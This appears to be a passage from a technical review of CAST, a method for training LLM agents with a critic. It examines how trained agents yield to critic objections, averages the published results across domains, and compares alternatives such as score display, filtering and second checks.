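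The results for the 8-billion-parameter critic are less certain. Its published scores with Qwen3-32B are identical to its scores with the trained 8-billion-parameter agent in all four domains, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

When the critic objected, trained agents kept their original action about half as often as untrained ones. Saeidi and colleagues present this as an improvement, but they do not separate resistance to correct objections from resistance to mistaken ones. About 24% of the actions that the 4-billion-parameter critic reviewed were faulty, and it wrongly objected to another 14%, so at most 64% of its objections were correct. For the 8-billion-parameter critic, the limit is 68%. Some of the resistance that training removed may therefore have been justified.

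CAST's training also gives the agent little reason to learn when to disagree, because it mostly teaches compliance with a better critic. The prompt requires the agent to try again and respect the feedback if the critic calls an action incorrect. The agent learns to imitate the actions the critic finally accepted, so it sees few examples, if any, of an agent rightly overruling the critic.

The results for the 4-billion-parameter agent suggest that compliance lowers performance. These results are simple averages across the four domains, calculated from the published scores.

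| Agent | Success in one run | Success in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.8% | 12.8% |
| Trained on successful runs without critiques | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| Trained on successful runs with critiques, working alone | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| Same agent, working with the critic | 28.5% | 14.1% |

Adding the critic raised success in a single run by about two points but lowered the chance of four successes by almost five. Two of the domains have only 18 and 20 tasks, so these differences could be noise. Training also did not help in every domain. All the training tasks came from retail, and on airline tasks the trained agent succeeded 19.0% of the time alone and 27.5% with the critic, compared with 32.5% for the untrained agent.

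A better training set would deliberately include false complaints from the critic and reward the agent for keeping its original action in those cases. The builder would then measure how often the agent accepts correct complaints and how often it resists false ones. Both measurements require knowing which complaints are correct.

### Which alternative suits which system

Showing an agent the scores is most likely to help when the agent is capable. Because the confidence-only version did so badly, the builder should include at least one score that changes as the agent gathers evidence, and should compare runs with and without the scores before relying on them. For a small agent, a filter is safer unless the builder can train the agent to use the scores.

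If correct answers are available during development, the builder can select critiques by their results and train the agent on those critiques. The builder needs answers only for the training tasks. Without an answer key, the builder can reasonably give uncertain judgements less weight in training, but this doesn't help an agent that is already running.

A quick, reliable second check is the most direct replacement for a threshold, because it can recover correct complaints while blocking false alarms. For coding agents, this might mean running a test that should fail if the critique is correct. The check is worthwhile if it takes less time and compute than the mistakes it prevents would waste. The builder can reserve it for complaints in the uncertain range, but it will then miss false alarms about which the critic is confident unless the builder also checks some high-scoring complaints.

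A threshold for discarding feedback is still the simplest option when the agent is weak, the correct answers are unknown, and checks take a lot of time or compute. If the system can run the task more than once, choosing among finished attempts may work better.
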